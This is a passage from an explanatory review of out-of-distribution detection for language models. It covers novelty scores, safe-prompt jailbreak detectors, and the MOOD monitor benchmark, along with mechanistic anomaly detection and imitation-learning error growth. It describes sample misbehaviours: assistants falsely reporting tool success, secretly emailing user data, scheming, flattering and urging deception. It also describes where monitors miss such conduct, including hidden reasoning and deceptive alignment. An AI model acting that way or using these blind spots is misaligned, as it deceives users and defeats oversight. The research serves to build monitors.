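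Because there are no categories, they fitted one Gaussian cloud to the embeddings of 10,000 BBC examples. For the background cloud of the relative Mahalanobis distance, they used 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of English web text. A negative relative score means that the text lies relatively close to the BBC examples. They also trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets of embeddings and used its output as a score. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

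| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other publishers | Reddit stories | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Mahalanobis, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
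| BBC-or-web classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The embeddings do far better than perplexity, especially on news from other publishers. The output embeddings beat the input embeddings there, which Ren and colleagues suggest is because a bad summary looks very different from a proper one. But the last three rows depend on the web text, which works much like the sample outliers in outlier exposure, so Hofmann and colleagues group these methods with those that need outlier data.

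Hofmann and colleagues also recomputed several of these scores with the same kind of summarizer, a partly independent check. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity scored 0.417 and the relative distance on outputs scored 0.934, both close to the 2022 figures. The plain Mahalanobis distance on outputs scored 0.627, down from 0.944 in 2022.

The results for translation differed even more. Both teams trained an English-to-French translator on the same standard collection and tested it on computing texts. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 in the 2022 experiment and 0.913 in the 2026 one. Part of the reason may be that Ren and colleagues trained for two million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. A developer can't assume that perplexity will perform on a new model as it did on an earlier one, even with the same training data and task.

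### Legal texts, and when to abstain

In the 2022 translation experiment, all nine scores Ren and colleagues compared failed on legal texts. None had an AUROC above 0.511, and the relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.389 on inputs and 0.355 on outputs. In Hofmann and colleagues' later tests, no detector scored above 0.65 on these texts. Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data, the highest share among their test sets.

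These legal texts were among the collections the translator translated best, though, so an alarm would have stopped good translations. The detector's failure to flag them matters only to someone who wants to know when the translator is outside its tested regime.

Ren and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the quality of each output directly, so that a system could write only when it was likely to do well, which they call selective generation. Paid raters graded summaries from 1 to 5, and Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the raters' ranking. Kendall's τ is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely.

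Perplexity predicted summary quality on the familiar BBC articles, with a τ of 0.256, but largely failed to do so on the unfamiliar chat conversations, where τ was 0.068. The output novelty score had a τ of only 0.053 on the BBC articles alone and 0.385 when all the sources were mixed. It separates good sources from bad ones but barely predicts which familiar articles will get poor summaries.

Perplexity and novelty complement each other, so Ren and colleagues converted each score to a percentile and added the two. A summary at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for novelty gets 110. One at the 70th for both gets 140, so the system would withhold it first. The sum reached a τ of 0.415 on the mixture, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone. For translation, where an automatic measure replaced the raters, the best such sum reached 0.361, compared with 0.286.

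As the system abstained on more inputs, it dropped the Reddit stories and chat conversations first. It kept nearly all of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was abstaining on about 30% of inputs. In the translation test, the legal texts were among the last it dropped. The correlations are modest, and with a τ of 0.415 many bad summaries still rank above good ones, but the combined score did better than either score alone at almost every abstention rate.

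### Larger models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) questioned whether results from small models would hold for large ones. They ran common detectors on Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, both without further training and after fine-tuning on the familiar data. They fine-tuned the models to write out an answer, as a chatbot does, whereas earlier work had trained a classifier.

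The best detector was a simple one based on cosine distance, which measures the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the embeddings of large models are isotropic, meaning that they spread out in all directions. The embeddings of the smaller models in the BERT family are anisotropic, so they crowd into part of the space. If every embedding lies within a narrow cone, the angle between a novel text and a familiar one is hardly larger than the angle between two familiar ones. The angle is more useful for detecting novel texts when the embeddings spread out.

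This suggests that developers should choose a detector based on results from the kind of model they will use. It doesn't establish which texts count as novel for a LLaMA model, which was trained on a great deal of web text before Liu and colleagues chose a reference set.

### Looking at single tokens

Averaging features across tokens can hide what is unusual about a text. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two features and two tokens per text. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In novel texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them.

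Their detector, AP-OOD, starts from the fact that a Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared gaps along a set of directions. It replaces the plain average in each direction with a weighted one. For a direction w and token features z_1 to z_T, the value is

v(text) = Σ_t a_t (w · z_t), with a_t = exp(β w · z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w · z_s),

and the novelty score adds up the squared gaps between v(text) and the same quantity for the whole reference set. Tokens that point along w count for more, and β controls how much more. When β is 0, all tokens count equally and the method can reduce to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

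With w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the example, w · z is 2 for one token of a familiar text and −2 for the other. The tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so v is 1.93. For the reference set, v is also 1.93, so the squared gap is 0. In a novel text, w · z is 0 for both tokens, so v is 0 and the squared gap is 3.7. AP-OOD learns its directions from 100,000 reference texts and leaves the language model unchanged.

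With the BBC summarizer, AP-OOD on input embeddings missed an average of 4.7% of novel texts at a 5% false alarm rate. The best earlier method that trains on familiar data alone missed 27.8%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the miss rates were 12.9% and 74.2%, respectively. The weighting seems to matter a great deal, since in a separate comparison of settings the average miss rate was 59% with β at 0 and 4% with β at 0.25.

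Translation was much harder. AP-OOD's average miss rate was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, the best earlier method. Hofmann and colleagues attribute perplexity's better performance on translation to the source sentence, which leaves a translator little freedom. High perplexity is therefore more likely to reflect an unfamiliar input than a choice between equally good wordings.

The developers ran these tests themselves. The version they call unsupervised does not train on outliers, but they used outlier data (C4 for the summarizer) to choose its settings, including β. They say that good results on particular datasets may not indicate a general ability to detect novel text, because most plausible inputs remain untested.

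### Modelling safe prompts

Guard models, which read prompts or responses and flag unsafe ones, usually learn from examples of harm, so a new kind of attack may get past them. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes modeling safe prompts instead and treating anything far from them as a possible threat. Its detector, T3, uses a reference set of about 40,000 harmless examples from three public collections of instructions and conversations.

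T3 converts each prompt into embeddings with three separate text models and computes four numbers from each embedding. For the first two, it draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour, then checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and counts how many. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test, then checks whether this ball contains any reference prompts and calculates what share of them it contains. A simple statistical model, fitted only to safe prompts, turns the twelve numbers into a novelty score.

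The table compares PolyGuard, a specialized guard model, with the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine to draw a boundary around the safe prompts. Each false alarm rate is measured with the detector set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts.

| Source of harmful text | T3, AUROC | T3, false alarms | PolyGuard, AUROC | PolyGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.783 | 53.2% |
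| Davidson | 0.991 | 3.5% | 0.879 | 22.2% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 17.2% | 0.790 | 54.5% |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.867 | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% | 0.790 | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.860 | 64.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% | 0.850 | 78.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.807 | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 0.801 | 87.1% |

T3 does very well on the first three sources, which contain offensive or hateful writing. Its results are uneven on the other six, which are collections of harmful requests or attacks. On four of those six, a guard model or commercial moderation service ranked prompts better than either version of T3.

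Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 reduces false alarms 37-fold on OffensEval, but they compare it with a guard model whose false-alarm rate was 75.2%. In their results, Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, had a rate of 51.7% on OffensEval and did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments.

The test design also limits what the good results show. The harmful texts came from the benchmarks and the safe ones from the instruction collections, so they differ in source as well as in harmfulness. T3 scored 0.990 on HatEval, for example, but that benchmark consists of tweets, so a detector could score well there by telling tweets from instructions. The tests in other languages have the same limitation. With an English reference set, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages on one benchmark, but this doesn't show whether T3 would accept a harmless question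 in Korean. A detector with an English reference set might flag it, as one of Feng and colleagues' monitors flagged harmless conversations in Swahili.

Two of the four numbers also depend on the other prompts in the test, so a harmful prompt may be easier to catch in a batch of similar ones than alone among ordinary requests.

Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which the familiar and novel examples came from the same source. They used pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred one reply, and treated the rejected replies as novel. This is closer to judging a model's behaviour than judging its inputs. Every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contain profanity and the two replies in a pair are often nearly identical. That explanation is reasonable, but the result would also be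 expected if the detectors had relied on differences between sources in the other tests.

T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 with 4.4% false alarms on attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, so it doesn't need crude or abusive wording to flag an attack. Whether it responds to the harm or to the style of the disguise remains open, and a comparison with harmless questions from real students would help to answer this.

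### Keeping a model within its domain

A company that builds an assistant for one purpose may want it to decline other requests or pass them on. Shaheen and Mendelson tested whether they could detect out-of-scope text from a model's internal processing. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder for each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features, here about 16,000, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe these features in words, such as "terms related to business acquisitions".

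The method has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the features over the tokens, discard those that are active on almost any text, and keep the ten strongest.
2. Over the reference texts, count how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next, C(i, j).
3. Estimate the probability of each pair and score a new text by the average of −log p over all its pairs.

The probability is

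p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where N(i) is the total count for feature i, D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. Suppose α is 1 and N(i) is 10,000. A pair that occurred 1,000 times has a probability of 0.04 and adds 3.3 to the average, and a pair that never occurred adds 10.2.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a likelihood ratio, a method from Andi Zhang and colleagues. It uses two copies of the language model, one fine-tuned on the reference texts, and flags a text if the fine-tuned copy does not give it a much higher probability than the original does. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this kind of ratio, with the original, web-trained model as the background distribution. The table gives results for the smaller Gemma model. The false alarm rates are again for a detector set to catch 95% of novel texts.

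| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Transitions, AUROC | Transitions, false alarms | Ratio, AUROC | Ratio, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 62% | 0.998 | 0.7% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.970 | 20% | 0.999 | 0.3% |
| One section of AG News | The other three (average) | 0.92 | 36% | 0.77 | 73% |
| Five kinds of request (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 15% | 0.975 | 15% |
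| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests outside the 150 | 0.739 | 83% | 0.866 | 56% |

The likelihood ratio was almost perfect when the whole genre changed. The feature transitions were better at telling one section of the news from another, and they need no fine-tuned copy. Neither method worked well on CLINC150, whose 150 kinds of request range from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson think their features are too coarse to separate so many narrow requests. The larger model raised the transitions' score there to 0.836 but lowered the average on AG News from 0.92 to 0.85.

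Some of the misses come from the labels. With business news as the reference, the detector accepted a story about a computer maker's quarterly loss that was filed under science and technology, though most readers would call it business news too. Shaheen and Mendelson's preprint has only one outside baseline, and they had not yet released their code, so other researchers still need to confirm the results.

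### New topics, new requests and harmful prompts

In these experiments, "out-of-distribution" can mean three things. A text can come from a new topic or source, such as a CNN article given to a summarizer trained on BBC articles. A user can ask for a new kind of task, as in CLINC150. Or the prompt can be harmful. The table lists AUROC ranges for detectors tested on more than one of these.

| Detector | New topic or source | New kind of request | Harmful text |
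|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.96–1.00 (BBC summarizer, outputs) | Not tested | 0.36–0.74 (toxic text, attacks and policy violations) |
| Feature transitions (smaller Gemma) | 0.88–0.99 | 0.74–0.97 | Not tested |

Success at detecting unfamiliar topics does not carry over to detecting harmful prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues made mathematics the familiar subject and philosophy, literature or cooking the novel ones, nearly every method did extremely well. But when they applied the relative Mahalanobis distance to embeddings of prompts, it did worse than guessing on all six attack collections. Their adaptation of the method may be partly to blame, because a plain Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe texts with an AUROC of 0.944 in a demonstration in the same paper. But the failure is also to be expected, because a harmful request can be in ordinary English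 on an ordinary subject, which gives a detector of unfamiliar subjects no basis for flagging it.

Detectors that recognize new topics are only partly successful at recognizing new requests. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector worked when the new requests were clearly different, such as restaurant bookings for an assistant that handles music and films, but much less well when the list of permitted requests was long and finely divided. Detectors can also miss text from a new source. Those that used BART's output scores missed nearly all the sentence pairs about image captions.

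Conversely, a detector fitted to safe prompts will tend to flag harmless prompts that differ from its examples. To show when a system has left its tested regime, such a detector would need the evaluation inputs as its reference set, but these studies used training data or samples of ordinary use. Evaluation sets are smaller, but this may not be a serious obstacle, since T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 reference prompts.

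## Can detectors catch a language model misbehaving in a new way?

When a language model misbehaves in a new way, the conversation is sometimes visibly odd, because the user has written in code or the reply is full of absurd flattery. In other cases the reply looks ordinary, and only the reason the model produced it is unusual. For example, a model may report a passed test in the same words whether it ran the test or made the result up.

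Detectors typically check only whether the prompt is unusual and miss evidence in the response, as Tint observes in *PROOD* (2025). *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) argues that researchers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards, not by how well it spots unfamiliar inputs.

### Seven failures left out of training

The Swahili experiment described earlier came from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for which Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors, leaving some well-known failures out of the training data. Existing guard models were unsuitable because their developers had already trained them on vast collections of known failures. To test those models on unfamiliar failures, researchers would first have to discover several new kinds, and developers would probably train the next generation of models against them.

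The training data included 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. One language model wrote the replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second model scored the harm. The seven test sets contain the failures that Feng and colleagues left out of the training data.

| Failure | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user asks, in a letter-substitution code, how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system |
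| Missing tools | A music tool returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready |
| Hidden tool calls | The user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails out the user's data without mentioning it |
| Insecure code | The assistant completes a web app with a database command that an attacker could hijack |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning plans to lure an angry driver into walking beside traffic |
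| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant lavishly praises a user for asking whether to skip a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | The assistant urges a shopper without a receipt to exaggerate and make a scene |

The prompts in the first four sets differ from the training data, while those in the last three come from the same source as the training data and only the replies are new.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check the training data for each failure. The model flagged "controlling" behaviour in 7.8% of the labelled training conversations and no other failure in more than 4% of either training set. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes, but if some are real, the controlling behaviour is less novel than the other failures. The test labels may also contain errors. In the published jailbreak example, the assistant only explains how aircraft navigate, so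 a monitor would arguably be right to accept the reply.

### What the monitors caught

Feng and colleagues' guard model is a pre-trained language model that they fine-tuned to estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. They added two novelty scores. One is the perplexity of the whole conversation, according to a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's features and those of safe training conversations. They combined the scores in a weighted sum:

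S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x).

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar harm the monitor caught. If λ were 0.05 (an invented value), a conversation 40 units further than usual from the safe ones would get 2 extra points. That could push a borderline conversation over the threshold, but not one that the guard model rated as clearly safe.

The table gives recall for monitors based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each threshold allows false alarms on 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so it depends on about 22 conversations.

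| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
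| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both scores raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar kinds of harm in the first row. For the seven novel failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best combination still missed about three novel failures in five.

No method that Feng and colleagues tried on this model caught even 20% of the conversations in any of the three sets covering deception about tools and insecure code. The best combination of methods also missed nearly half of the scheming conversations, even though the assistant writes out its plan in them. If a model kept its plan out of its written reasoning, these monitors would have less evidence to use.

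### Why some failures stayed hidden

Perplexity works well when many words in a conversation are surprising, as in a flattering reply, but poorly when only a few are, because the score averages over the whole conversation. A false claim that a tool worked, for example, may take only a dozen tokens. If a conversation has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If ten of those tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises only to 2.3. If a hundred do, it rises to 7.4.

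To study the distance score, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger guard model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, so the distance score added little. Conversations with tool deception or insecure code lay far from the line, and recall on them had the largest proportional gains but stayed low. Adding the distance score raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools, compared with 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. The detector can therefore miss a conversation that lies far from the familiar ones, perhaps because λ is too small to override a guard model that rates the conversation as clearly safe.

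The distance score also depends on which features it uses. The version in the table uses the guard model's features at the last token. Feng and colleagues tried five alternatives, such as averaging over all tokens or using the pre-trained model's features, and average recall fell to between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. They compared the features on the same novel test sets as the main results, so if this comparison guided their choice, the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

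### False alarms, size and variety

The gain from novelty detection also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, average recall was 33.7% for the guard model alone and at most 36.0% with a novelty score. At 2%, it was 44.1% for the guard model and 56.3% with the distance score. (In this second set of results, the figures at 1% differ from the main ones by up to 1.7 points, so small gaps mean little.)

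These rates cover only familiar safe conversations. The monitor with the distance score flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations, while the one with perplexity flagged 10.9% and the guard model alone flagged none.

Adding a novelty detector can improve recall more than using a bigger guard model. With both novelty scores, a Qwen monitor of 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7%, against 36.0% for a guard model of 32 billion parameters alone. The results for Gemma are less encouraging. With both scores, the 27-billion-parameter monitor reached 40.8%, which is lower than the 9-billion version and only 0.4 points above its own guard model. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma.

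An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one, because their scores were highly correlated.

Developers might instead train guard models on more kinds of failure and hope that the models generalise to new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven failures to the training data and measuring recall on the one left out. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but it reached only 1.9% on insecure code.

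Some of that gain may come from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of tool deception helps a monitor catch the other. Feng and colleagues also trained six monitors, each with one extra failure added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Together, the six caught 58.4% of scheming and 23.5% of hidden tool calls, so training one monitor on all the failures at once did help with those two. For most of the others, the two approaches performed similarly. The comparison somewhat favors the six monitors, because with a 1% false alarm rate each, they could together flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

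### Ordinary output for an unusual reason

A false claim about a playlist leaves evidence in the conversation, in the form of an error message, but other failures may leave no evidence in the text. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to catch these failures.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a model that predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model has worked out but its output doesn't reveal.) Normally, the diamond appears in the predicted pictures because a stable object is reflecting light into the cameras. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake between two frames, the pictures look the same but have a different cause. Christiano suggested finding an explanation for the model's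 predictions on trusted examples, then checking whether it still applies to each new input.

In general, let f measure some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the detector calculates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the normal explanation accounts for. The method therefore looks for outliers in how the model handles an input, whereas an ordinary novelty detector looks for outliers among the inputs themselves. The model may handle a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally.

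Christiano hoped that this would also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves some other goal, then misbehaves once deployed. One objection is that the same goal drives the good and the bad behaviour, so in a sense the model's reason never changes. A detector also has to accept honest responses to new situations, and one permissive enough to do that might accept the misbehaviour too. Christiano replies that in training the decision to be honest stays fixed and the model's answers vary only with its beliefs about the world, but after deployment they vary with its strategy.

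Which side is right depends on how finely an explanation distinguishes between mechanisms. When Christiano wrote, ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers can still run experiments with a statistical substitute for an explanation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). It fine-tuned eight models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families to behave oddly on twelve sets of questions, most of them with yes-or-no answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule if "Bob" appeared. For addition, Bob's rule accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such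 as 23 + 45 = 78. For questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 people, his rule is to say yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries, which is often right.

The detector never receives any of Bob's questions in training. It works in three steps:

1. For each layer of the model, train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict Alice's answers to easy questions from that layer's features.
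2. For each question, list the outputs of all the probes, one number per layer.
3. Fit a Gaussian cloud to the lists from Alice's easy questions, and score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the cloud.

Mallen and colleagues then tested whether the score could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They trained on the easiest quarter of each set and tested on the hardest quarter, because in practice people can check a model's answers only on questions they find manageable.

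The best probes had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the question sets. The AUROC was almost perfect on all except capital cities, science questions and authors, where the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

Every normal prompt in this test named Alice and every odd one named Bob, so a detector could have succeeded just by responding to the name. EleutherAI made a harder version with 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The detector's reference examples used four of the Alice-role names, and the test used the other twelve. The original detector did significantly worse on this version with Mistral 7B.

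### Weaker results on another model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran a range of detectors on the harder version with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC. The local outlier factor compares the crowding around a new point with the crowding around its neighbours. Attribution estimates how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no".

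| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Sparse autoencoder, number of features absent from the reference examples | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis distance | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

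The quantum entropy score does best, but it also uses the unlabelled test questions as a batch, so it can't catch odd behaviour the first time it appears.

The more elaborate methods did no better than simple scores on activations, the model's raw internal features. The sparse autoencoder's results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance across question sets and layers, which suggests that the two methods make the same distinctions. Attribution's results were less closely correlated, at 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed. But combining it with activations did not raise average performance.

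The averages also hide a gap between arithmetic and other subjects. On each of the five arithmetic sets, the best detector scored at least 0.97 on both models. On each of the other five, the best detector for Llama scored between 0.56 and 0.74. Three of those five are not fair tests, because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions, so there was nothing to detect.

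The failures on the other two sets, city populations and review sentiment, are real. On populations, the best detector scored 0.99 for Mistral and 0.58 for Llama. The right answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones, an unplanned shift that could confuse any detector. But the same shift applied to Mistral, so it can't fully explain the gap. On sentiment, the best detector reached only about 0.75 for either model, and even that figure comes from picking the best of many detectors after the results were in.

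EleutherAI found that the distance between the two contexts inside the model explained most of the variation. For each layer, the researchers computed

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance,

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average features for the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, which means that the gap between the averages was less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few did badly above 0.1. Llama's two contexts were generally closer together than Mistral's. An operator can't use this measure to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires labelled examples of the odd behaviour. The spread of the model's output logits, which needs no such labels, was only weakly related to it.

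Llama's odd behaviour was weaker than Mistral's but still unmistakable on the population and sentiment questions. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect, and it stopped prioritising the work.

One result does support Christiano's idea. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations separated Alice's questions from Bob's with an AUROC of 0.83 when both gave the same answer, and 0.79 when their answers differed. So the detector could often flag a Bob question even when the answer was no different. That could mean that the faulty rule produces distinctive activations, or only that the model represents the two groups of names differently, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

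### Misbehaviour that nobody trained in

Researchers trained the quirky models to behave oddly, and it is unclear whether this makes the behavior easier or harder to detect than one that arises by itself. It could be easier because each model has a single faulty rule with a clear trigger. A model that picks up a habit of flattery during ordinary training may also flatter in its reference examples, so a detector would treat the habit as normal. It could be harder because fine-tuning may add only a small switch between two ways of answering, while a model that learns to deceive people without being taught to might need extra steps to keep its answers consistent, and those steps could leave a larger trace.

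Johnston and colleagues call their manipulations quite artificial and warn that detectors might do no better than chance on real tasks. Deliberate effort can also defeat detectors that read a model's internal activity, and EleutherAI did not test its own detectors against attacks.

ARC proposed more natural tests that don't require training a quirk into the model. In one, a character in a story gives a wrong answer, either because the model doesn't have the right one or because it predicts that the character would get it wrong. Given many examples of the first case, a detector would have to flag the second, even though the text could be identical in both.

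## What happens when a system's own actions make its situation unfamiliar?

The novel inputs discussed so far came from outside the system: a new camera, an unfamiliar article, a user who writes in code. But a system that acts also helps determine its next input. If a program steering a car lets it drift towards the verge, the next camera image shows the verge, where the drivers whose recordings trained the program may never have gone. In that case the program has no relevant examples to steer by, so it is more likely to make another mistake and take the car further off the road.

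Self-induced shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own earlier actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call it auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They contrast it with the shift that occurs when a crash-prediction program is trained on summer data and is then used on snowy roads, since the snow would have fallen whatever the program did.

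### How errors compound

The mathematics of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The developer records each situation (state) the expert met and the action the expert chose, then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the learner's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

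Suppose the task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the states the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. If every mistake stayed isolated, the learner would make Tε mistakes on average. But ε describes only the expert's states, and a single mistake can take the learner out of them. The worst case follows in three steps:

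1. Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
2. After the first mistake, every remaining step may go wrong. The extra cost is at most T.
3. The rates ε_t average ε over T steps, so they add up to Tε. Multiplying by T gives the bound.

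cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake were isolated. It reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% error rate on step one and none afterwards, and if an error there ruins the whole run, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The table also shows a less extreme case, in which the learner errs at the same rate on every step and never recovers from its first mistake.

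| Steps (ε = 0.001) | Isolated mistakes | Equal error rate, no recovery | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps the limit on mistakes equals the number of steps, so the theorem no longer rules out a run in which the learner makes a mistake at every step. The developer would not see this risk in an ordinary test, because the learner would still choose correctly on 99.9% of held-out examples from the expert's recordings.

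### Learning from the states the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first learner on the recordings.
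2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new learner on the whole dataset and return to step 2. After enough rounds, keep the learner that does best in validation.

In the driving example, the dataset soon contains pictures of the verge, each with an expert's instruction for steering back. After enough rounds, the guarantee becomes

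cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now an error rate on the states that the learners themselves reach. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always bring the car back at an extra cost of 3, then u is 3 and the middle term is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. DAgger therefore helps most where mistakes are easy to undo.

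Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. It needs an expert who can say what to do in situations that an expert would never get into. It also requires letting a half-trained learner make mistakes, which is acceptable in a game but much less so on a road. Developers can reduce this risk by letting the expert choose some of the actions during the early rounds. The procedure also changes the reference set, so a novelty detector fitted to DAgger's dataset would accept the verge of the road, while one fitted to the expert's recordings would flag it.

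### Forecasts that change what they forecast

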